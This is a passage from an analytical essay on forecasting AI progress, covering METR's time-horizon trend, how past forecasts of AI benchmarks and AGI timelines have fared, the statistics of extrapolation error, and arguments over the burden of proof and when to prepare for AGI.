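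With 92 pairs, the uncertainty on that 60% is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than guessing. The score also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. TasteVal uses the results of running the experiments, which are better evidence of good judgment, but it can do so only because its experiments are quick and easy to score.

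Forecasts depend heavily on how far TasteVal's results apply to real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that, relative to general capability, AI's choice of experiments is improving as fast in leading companies' research as on TasteVal, where each experiment uses a single chip.

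### A test of whether the slopes are equal

The most important question is whether the gap in time horizons between METR's tasks and ordinary work is growing. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, a fifteenfold gap means that ordinary work stays about 14 months behind. If the horizon for ordinary work doubles only every seven months, the gap will grow to about 46-fold after one year and 140-fold after two.

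A company could measure whether gains carry over to ordinary work by running successive models on the same past requests from its staff. Using the same requests would prevent the tasks from getting harder as the models improve, and keeping only requests that someone eventually completed would remove the impossible ones. The people who made the requests could judge the results without knowing which model produced them. For judgment tasks, the company could use past decisions whose outcomes it now knows, such as choices among research projects, provided the models hadn't seen those outcomes in training.

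Such a test should detect a threefold widening of the gap in a year, because errors in the estimated task lengths would affect all the models alike. If the gap stayed the same for judgment tasks as well as for coding, the main objection to using METR's chart to forecast general ability would be much weaker. If it tripled, the chart could still forecast progress in checkable work, but forecasts of AGI would need a separate trend for everything else. OpenAI's records of agents' work in its research organisation go back at least to January 2026, so the company could start with models from most of the past year.

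## How well extrapolation has done so far

Until a company runs such a test, the best check on extrapolation is its record. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release to November 2026, 21 months later, gives a horizon of eight hours. The best models had reached about 40 hours by then. People who expected the trend to continue did better than those who expected it to slow, but they still underestimated the horizon by a factor of about five.

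### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

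Todd's example from mathematics is FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he predicted scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which were higher than most forecasters expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that.

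He gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer.

A different group had forecast results on the same benchmark much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

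| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score already exceeded the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement. Later forecasts were much higher.

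Still, extrapolating the odds of a right answer would have worked well. Those odds grew about 34-fold in the year the score rose from 2% to 40.7%. Someone who assumed at the end of 2025 that they would keep growing at that rate would have predicted a score of about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. This is only one benchmark and two data points, but it shows how much depends on the scale a forecaster uses.

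Few people predicted AI's success on famous open problems. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving problems with known answers. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

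Sceptics have a better record on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But a sceptic who called progress "pretty slow and incremental" in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* was wrong about the pace on nearly every benchmark, even if the prediction about 2030 turns out to be right.

Extrapolation has also done well at predicting AI's forecasting ability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the best bots by 20 points. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer 2026, too small to distinguish from luck.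 Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting, but now thinks they are close to the best people (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Within weeks, METR reported a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, more than halfway to that median on a logarithmic scale, with ten months left.

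The measurement alone was weak evidence because its interval was wide. At the low end, 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 was barely better than the five-hour model Cotra had started from. Cotra relied more on the number of very long tasks the model could do, and on agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

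By November the time horizon was about 40 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December, about twice the January forecast and half the March one. Cotra was right that the January forecast was too low, but seems to have overcorrected in March.

Both of Cotra's forecasts assumed fairly steady growth, so the main difficulty was choosing the growth rate. METR's January report gave five different doubling times, depending on the tasks and the starting year. The table shows what each would have predicted for November 2026, starting from five hours in November 2025:

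| Trend since | Original tasks | Enlarged task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 23 hours | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 51 hours | 86 hours |

The actual figure of about 40 hours is near the middle of the range, though METR had changed its tasks again by then. Anyone who says extrapolation worked in 2026 has to say which one, because straight lines through much the same data gave forecasts that differed almost fivefold after a year.

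Cotra also forecast ten particular feats, and scored the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five fields, Cotra had given one feat an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier feats and one of the harder ones.

By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a passable visual novel. Research-level mathematics was arguably the only harder task it had managed. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but good forecasts would also have produced this number of successes. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics. No AI had organised a wedding, and Cotra wasn't sure that any had organised a child's birthday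 party.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have also expected too much. The eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought plausible for August 2025 arrived about six months later. In response to the slower progress, Greenblatt cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt also predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, but that forecast proved too low on progress. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, it gives about 15 hours in November 2026, while the actual horizon was 40 hours.

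*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented forecast of fast AI progress. In its scenario, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, events the scenario predicted for the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

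The 65% depends on some choices by the graders, who were grading their own predictions. The average over individual predictions is 75%, but seven of the 15 are about compute, so the AI Futures Project weighted each category equally instead. Time horizons kept pace with the curve the group had meant to publish, but advanced only 66% as fast as the curve it did publish, which contained an error.

The grades improved during 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. But time horizons now look well behind it. A central version of the scenario's model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November,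 the best models' 50% horizon, which is always longer than their 80% horizon, was about one week.

The group's own dates have moved with the data, getting later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a date that moves by two years in eight months depends heavily on the latest few models, and Greenblatt's experience shows how misleading a few models can be.

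Company leaders and famous researchers have a worse record on claims with firm deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only one was correct, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

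This conflicts less with Todd's more favorable assessment of company leaders than it seems to, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss and covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. But some predictions are off by much more than six months. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk promised full self-driving within about a year in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025.

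In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. He has since said he was thinking only of reading scans. AI did get much better at that, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton's mistake was to forecast the future of a whole job from a trend in image recognition that he had roughly right.

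Anthropic's most important forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. That August, co-founder Jack Clark still thought such a system could be built by the end of 2026, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. AI may already meet this standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines and has only a few months left.

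Forecasters expected too little progress in 2025 and 2026, but they have not always done so. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was.

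### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

Trends outside AI have much longer records. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes two in which experts repeatedly predicted a levelling-off too soon. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* expected growth in solar installations to level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations kept projecting that the decline in birth rates was about to slow in countries where they were falling. The decline continued, though South Korea's may have ended in 2025.

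The airspeed record rose for about 70 years as engineers replaced propellers with jets and then built faster jets, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Under Lindy's law, the trend would have had only a one-in-eight chance that year of ending within ten years. Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane, the X-15, had flown twice as fast in 1967, but governments and airlines saw too little benefit in faster jets to pay for them. A trend that depends on rising spending can therefore end while further progress is still technically possible, and AI progress depends heavily on rising spending.

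### How errors grow with distance

Three striking examples can't show how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. Starting from a past date, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the forecast with actual costs up to 20 years later.

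Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount $\mu$, the trend, plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year moves the starting point for every later year. A forecaster with $m$ years of data estimates the trend as the average yearly change, $\hat\mu$, and extends it for $s$ years. The error is then

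$$s(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_s)$$

where $n_1$ to $n_s$ are the shocks in the years ahead. Those $s$ shocks contribute $sK^2$ to the variance. The estimated trend is an average of $m$ yearly changes, so its own variance is $K^2/m$, and extending it for $s$ years multiplies this by $s^2$. Together,

$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(s + \frac{s^2}{m}\right)$$

With seven years of data, the bracket is $1 + 1/7$, or about 1.14, for a one-year forecast and $7 + 7$, or 14, for a seven-year forecast. The seven-year variance is therefore 12.25 times as large, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.5 times as large. Farmer and Lafond's full formula also includes a factor for uncertainty about $K$, but that factor is the same for every forecast length, so it cancels out of these ratios.

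Cotra's January forecast is on course to miss by about one doubling after a year. If that is typical, a forecast over seven years, about the length of METR's trend since 2019, would typically miss by 3.5 doublings, or a factor of 11. At 3.6 months per doubling, that error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about a year.

Someone who thinks the current trend began in 2024 has less than three years of data, and the full formula needs more than three. Testing more models each year would improve the estimate of the shocks but not of the slope, because the average yearly change in a random walk depends only on the first and last points. The slope estimate improves only as the trend gets older.

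Farmer and Lafond found that the formula described the real errors well once they corrected for the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. METR's horizons are growing much faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data, so the errors in extrapolating them could be larger than those for solar panels or chemicals.

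Knowing the cause of a trend may improve forecasts less than people hope. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and the two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production grows steadily, knowing how much has been produced adds little to knowing the date. Likewise, a forecast of AI progress based on compute should be more accurate than one based on time mainly when growth in compute changes.

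### Trends that nobody remembers

These results make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full period. One was nuclear power, which a forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to leave out. Its costs rose by a factor of two or three, and for decades experts' cost forecasts for US plants were too low by about a factor of three.

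People select AI trends in a similar way, and METR's chart is famous partly because its trend has lasted. In 2020, a popular chart showed the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in language models. OpenAI's largest model had gone from 1.5 billion to 175 billion in little more than a year, and another such jump would have taken it to about 20 trillion by late 2021. But in 2022 DeepMind showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat much larger ones if it trained on more text, and people stopped using the chart to predict AI's future.

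The results since March 2025 are the best answer to this worry, because METR published its trend line before they came in. They support the claim that rapid growth would continue. But they cover only 20 months, and all the models come from one period of heavy investment, so the results are weaker evidence than the same number of results from independent trends.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

Nobody can check AGI forecasts in the same way, because AGI has never arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts are also unstable. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Changing the wording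 of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Even specific predictions about the path to AGI can be hard to settle. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

So far, accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores hasn't distinguished between people with different views on AGI, though it would still be useful if it did. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. Some people with later dates expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but think the scores are weaker evidence of general ability.

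Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and a year's benchmark results are 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a probability of 27%. If the results are equally likely either way, the probability stays at 20%, however well someone predicted them. Forecasts about work that AI still does badly, such as organising a wedding, would distinguish between the two camps better than forecasts about another mathematics benchmark.

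The forecasts of AGI itself will be more decisive. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If two forecasters gave 65% and 1% on the same question, AGI's arrival by the deadline would favour the first by 65 to 1, but its failure to arrive would favour the second by less than 3 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 35% chance.

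## Who bears the burden of proof

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against the outcome, so arguments about these forecasts often become arguments about who has to prove what. Sceptics say that imminent AGI is an extraordinary claim, so those who expect it must prove it. Those who expect it reply that the trends now favour them, so sceptics must explain why progress will stop. Neither side usually says what follows if the other fails to meet its burden.

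### Three meanings of the phrase

In a debate, whoever makes a claim has to give reasons for it. The philosopher Douglas Walton stressed that the burden of proof depends on the kind of discussion. If one person asserts something and the other only doubts it, only the person asserting it has to prove anything, but if they assert opposite things, both have to prove their claims.

People also use the phrase to talk about probability. When they call a claim extraordinary, they usually mean it was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. Or they may be talking about who has to make a case before a government or company acts or declines to act.

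Who owes evidence for a risk estimate, how likely the harm is, and whether to take precautions are separate questions. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing this winter. The engineer owes reasons for that figure, and a collapse is improbable even if the figure is right. The city should probably still close the bridge for an inspection, even though nobody has proved that it will fall.

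The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007) that theorists have carried the burden of proof over from law into discussions where it doesn't fit. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. People who only want to know what is true don't need one, because each piece of evidence can make them somewhat more or less confident. An argument that falls well short of proof might still raise the probability of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 15%. If the argument fails completely, the probability goes back to 5%, not to zero.

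### Is AGI an extraordinary claim?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. One way to make this exact is to ask how many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false. The answer depends on how probable the claim was to begin with:

| Probability before the evidence | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
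|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 times | 999 times | 8,991 times |
| 1% | 11 times | 99 times | 891 times |
| 5% | 2.1 times | 19 times | 171 times |

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy, looks for a reasonable starting point. He thinks that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, almost no startup becomes the next Google, so a founder who predicts that theirs will needs unusually good reasons.

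For AI, the chance that any particular century is the most important one depends heavily on how many centuries it is compared with. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that chance is less than one in ten million. If the decisive step comes within the next 100,000 years, which Karnofsky finds reasonable, it is about one in 1,000.

For a more direct comparison, Karnofsky cites a report that forecasts AGI from little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build it without success. Its central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

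The rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030. If AI research began in 1956, it has gone 70 years without producing AGI, and the rule gives a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, that it succeeds in the next four. This estimate is generous because the rule assumes that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. If that first-year chance was one in 300, the same method gives about 1%.

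AGI by 2030 starts out improbable, but far less improbable than telepathy. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 11 times more likely if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't, to reach 10%. Recent progress is much easier to explain if AGI is close than if it is a century away, but it is less useful for distinguishing between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2040.

Sceptics also cite the history of AI hype, which Karnofsky thinks adds little to the burden of proof. Expectations of human-level AI were too high between 1956 and 1973, but few experts made similar forecasts for some time afterward, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. He took economic history more seriously. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which made him especially sceptical of forecasts that AI would transform the world by 2036.

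### What someone who denies the trend owes

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, they should be able to say what it assumes about data centres and algorithms, and where earlier models went wrong. If they don't have one, they should explain why they don't start from Lindy's law.

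It is fair to demand this of someone who says "never", but many sceptics make a weaker claim. Someone who says only that the case for AGI is unproven hasn't made a forecast. Even sceptics without a model can cite Lindy's law, which by Alexander's own calculation gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. Some sceptics dispute only the step from a long software horizon to AGI.

Alexander's demand is strongest against people who infer "this one will end soon" from "every exponential ends". At the current pace, models will reach a time horizon of one working year in the summer of 2028. Anyone who says the curve will flatten before then is making a claim about timing and should give a reason for it, such as an expected shortage of chips or money.

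The blogger theahura writes in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that advocates of AI once had the burden of proof, but that nobody has given a good reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing that people can do. A company could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings.

The lack of a known obstacle is good evidence only if people would probably have found one by now. Hahn and Oaksford make this point with drug safety. If many careful trials find no side effects, the drug is probably safe, but nobody should conclude that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them. AI is somewhere in between, because researchers have looked hard for limits but may not have run into all of them yet. Even if AI could learn every job from recordings, this wouldn't show that companies will have made the recordings by 2030.

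### The revenue argument

In May 2026, the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that people who distrust speculation should no longer expect AGI to be far off. Schubert thinks they once had good reason to expect that. Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors*, for instance, compared AI's computing power with the brain's and gave a median date of around 2052, but its dates moved by decades depending on the biological comparison used.

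METR's chart requires fewer assumptions, and Schubert thinks revenue requires fewer still, because it records what people pay. If revenue keeps growing, AI could become a large share of the economy within a decade. Very long timelines would require that growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects this. He dismisses the objection that AI is all hype, arguing that people who use a product every day are less likely to be wrong about its value than investors are about a company's future worth.

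Bouchard replied in the comments on Schubert's post that this method would predict that any fast-growing company will take over the world. Extending Tesla's best years would eventually have Tesla account for the entire world economy, and extending a car's acceleration would eventually take it past the speed of light. Bouchard argued that people reject these forecasts because they know what would stop the trend, so they also need to know what is driving AI revenue. Useful but narrow AI or an investment bubble could produce the same figures.

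Bouchard is right that the growth can't last. The faster a company grows, the sooner it has to slow down, whatever happens to the technology. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Three more years at that rate would bring its annual revenue to about $120 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. By contrast, a sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales, growing 15% a year, would take over 60 years to overtake today's US economy.

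The slowdown soon began. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%. Computing costs also rose, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million operating loss.

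Still, growth of 47% a quarter compounds to more than fourfold a year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure for the same months of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calls the latest month's increase startling but notes the company's warning to investors that growth may slow sharply.

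A commenter called JoshYou had written in the discussion of Schubert's post that Anthropic's run rate was approaching $45 billion in early May. If so, it grew about 1.8-fold in six months, or roughly threefold a year. JoshYou also quoted an analysis of fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates typically fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The table applies that pattern to Anthropic, starting from $81 billion and threefold annual growth:

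| What happens to the growth rate | Annual revenue after 3 years | Annual revenue after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | $2.2 trillion | $4,800 trillion |
| It falls by a third with each doubling | $0.8 trillion | $6 trillion |
| It falls by half with each doubling | $0.6 trillion | $2 trillion |

The top row is the absurd result Bouchard describes. The other two are possible, and they would make Anthropic larger than any company today. They are only illustrations, because the pattern comes from much smaller companies and Anthropic's growth fell far more steeply between the second and third quarters than it does in these rows. But they show what is wrong with Schubert's claim about the burden of proof. Fast-growing companies normally slow down, so a sceptic needs no special argument to expect a slowdown. A sceptic does need an argument to claim that growth will stop at $200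 billion, and Schubert needs one to claim that it will continue until AI is a large share of the economy.

Revenue growth also doesn't establish that AGI is coming. Another commenter, Craig Green, thought that today's AI could drive a lot of economic growth even if technical problems stalled progress toward AGI. JoshYou agreed that the revenue doesn't prove that transformative AI is imminent, but considered it strongly suggestive. I would expect fast revenue growth for at least a few years whether progress toward AGI continues or stalls, so it can't be very strong evidence for either.

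Schubert also considers a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which cautious people might trust more than the trends. The institute asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms the best people at research, coding and leadership. They expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and a fall in US labour force participation from 61% to 55%. Schubert gives the survey less weight than the trends, partly because the economists may not have fully accepted the scenario. As the commenter David Mathers pointed out, the survey is compatible with AGI arriving soon. The economists were forecasting the effects of very capable AI, not when it would arrive, so sceptics can't use their answers to show that AGI is far away.

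### How much each claim has to prove

"AGI by 2030", "no AGI by 2030" and "at least a 10% chance of AGI by 2030" need different amounts of support. Three of the four premises in the argument from curve to AGI are still in doubt: that the measure matters for AGI, that the trend lasts long enough, and that the level it reaches is AGI or leads to it in time. The probability that the whole argument succeeds is the product of the three, each judged on the assumption that the ones before it hold. If all three are equally probable, each claim requires the following:

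| Claim about AGI by 2030 | Probability each premise needs |
|---|---|
| Almost certain (95%) | 98% |
| More likely than not | Above 79% |
| At least a 10% chance | At least 46% |
| Less than a one-in-1,000 chance | Below 10% |

Someone who thinks each premise is slightly more likely to be false than true should therefore still give AGI by 2030 about a 10% chance. To be nearly certain of it, they would need to have hardly any doubt about any premise. Amodei comes close to that level of confidence. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes him as expecting AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is at the other end of the range of experts it describes, with a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both Amodei and Erdil need to give reasons for their dates.

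Very low probabilities also need strong justification. Bouchard's estimate for the end of 2032 is well below one in 1,000, which requires either overwhelming doubt about one premise or strong doubt about all three. It also requires ruling out other routes to AGI, such as a new method that doesn't depend on today's trend, so the failure of the argument from the curve isn't enough to justify the estimate.

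The claim "no AGI by 2030" is ambiguous without a probability. A speaker who is 90% sure of it gives AGI a 10% chance, and so agrees with someone who says the chance is at least 10% and means exactly 10%. The two could argue for hours about who has the burden of proof without disagreeing about the probability. Someone who doubts other people's numbers but offers none has nothing to defend in a debate, but they need some estimate once they have to decide whether to prepare.

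### Acting before the proof is in

Evidence never completely settles a scientific question, so scientists have to decide when they have enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

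Suppose preparing for AGI costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$ if AGI arrives. If $p$ is the probability that it arrives, preparing is worth it on average when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If preparing for AGI costs one-twentieth of the loss it would avert, it is worthwhile when the probability of AGI is above 5%. A government that gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should therefore prepare, even though it thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then. If the preparations would avert only half as much, the threshold rises to 10%.

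Policies with greater drawbacks need a higher probability to justify them. A policy whose drawbacks amount to 12, perhaps because it holds back useful technology, is worth adopting to avert the same loss of 20 only if the probability is above 60%. So someone with a 10% estimate can consistently support emergency planning and oppose a halt to AI development. If a policy would make the outcome worse, no probability is high enough to justify it.

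This calculation assumes the government must prepare now or never. Waiting is better if a clear warning would come early enough to prepare, because the government may learn that it doesn't need to spend the money. But at METR's current pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a government whose preparations take two years shouldn't count on getting one in time. Declining to prepare is also a decision, and on these numbers it makes sense only if the probability is below 5%, so both sides owe an estimate of that probability.

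The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could avoid such value judgments by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Heather Douglas answered in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists must make judgment calls before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm may count more borderline cases as tumours.

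Forecasters who use METR's data have to choose which tasks and starting year to include. Depending on those choices, METR's January report supported doubling times from 89 to 196 days. A forecaster who fears being caught unprepared might choose the shortest one, then use the forecast to argue for preparing. That counts the same fear twice, because the threshold for preparing is already set low to account for the greater harm of being unprepared. It's better to publish forecasts for several doubling times and apply caution only when setting the threshold.

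### When the probabilities are guesses

A threshold is of little use if nobody can estimate the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make this objection about estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They see only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to use similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. The third, and the only one left, is personal judgment.

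People's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Bouchard mentions a survey in which asking the question differently changed the answer by a factor of 750,000.

A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because it is almost no evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that the second never gives a number below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on very rare events, and even there their scores are nearly the same. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone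 who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict AI development. They argue that a government limiting people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept this principle of legitimate government however large they think the risk is. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader is right, because the claim about restrictions is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

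Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy.

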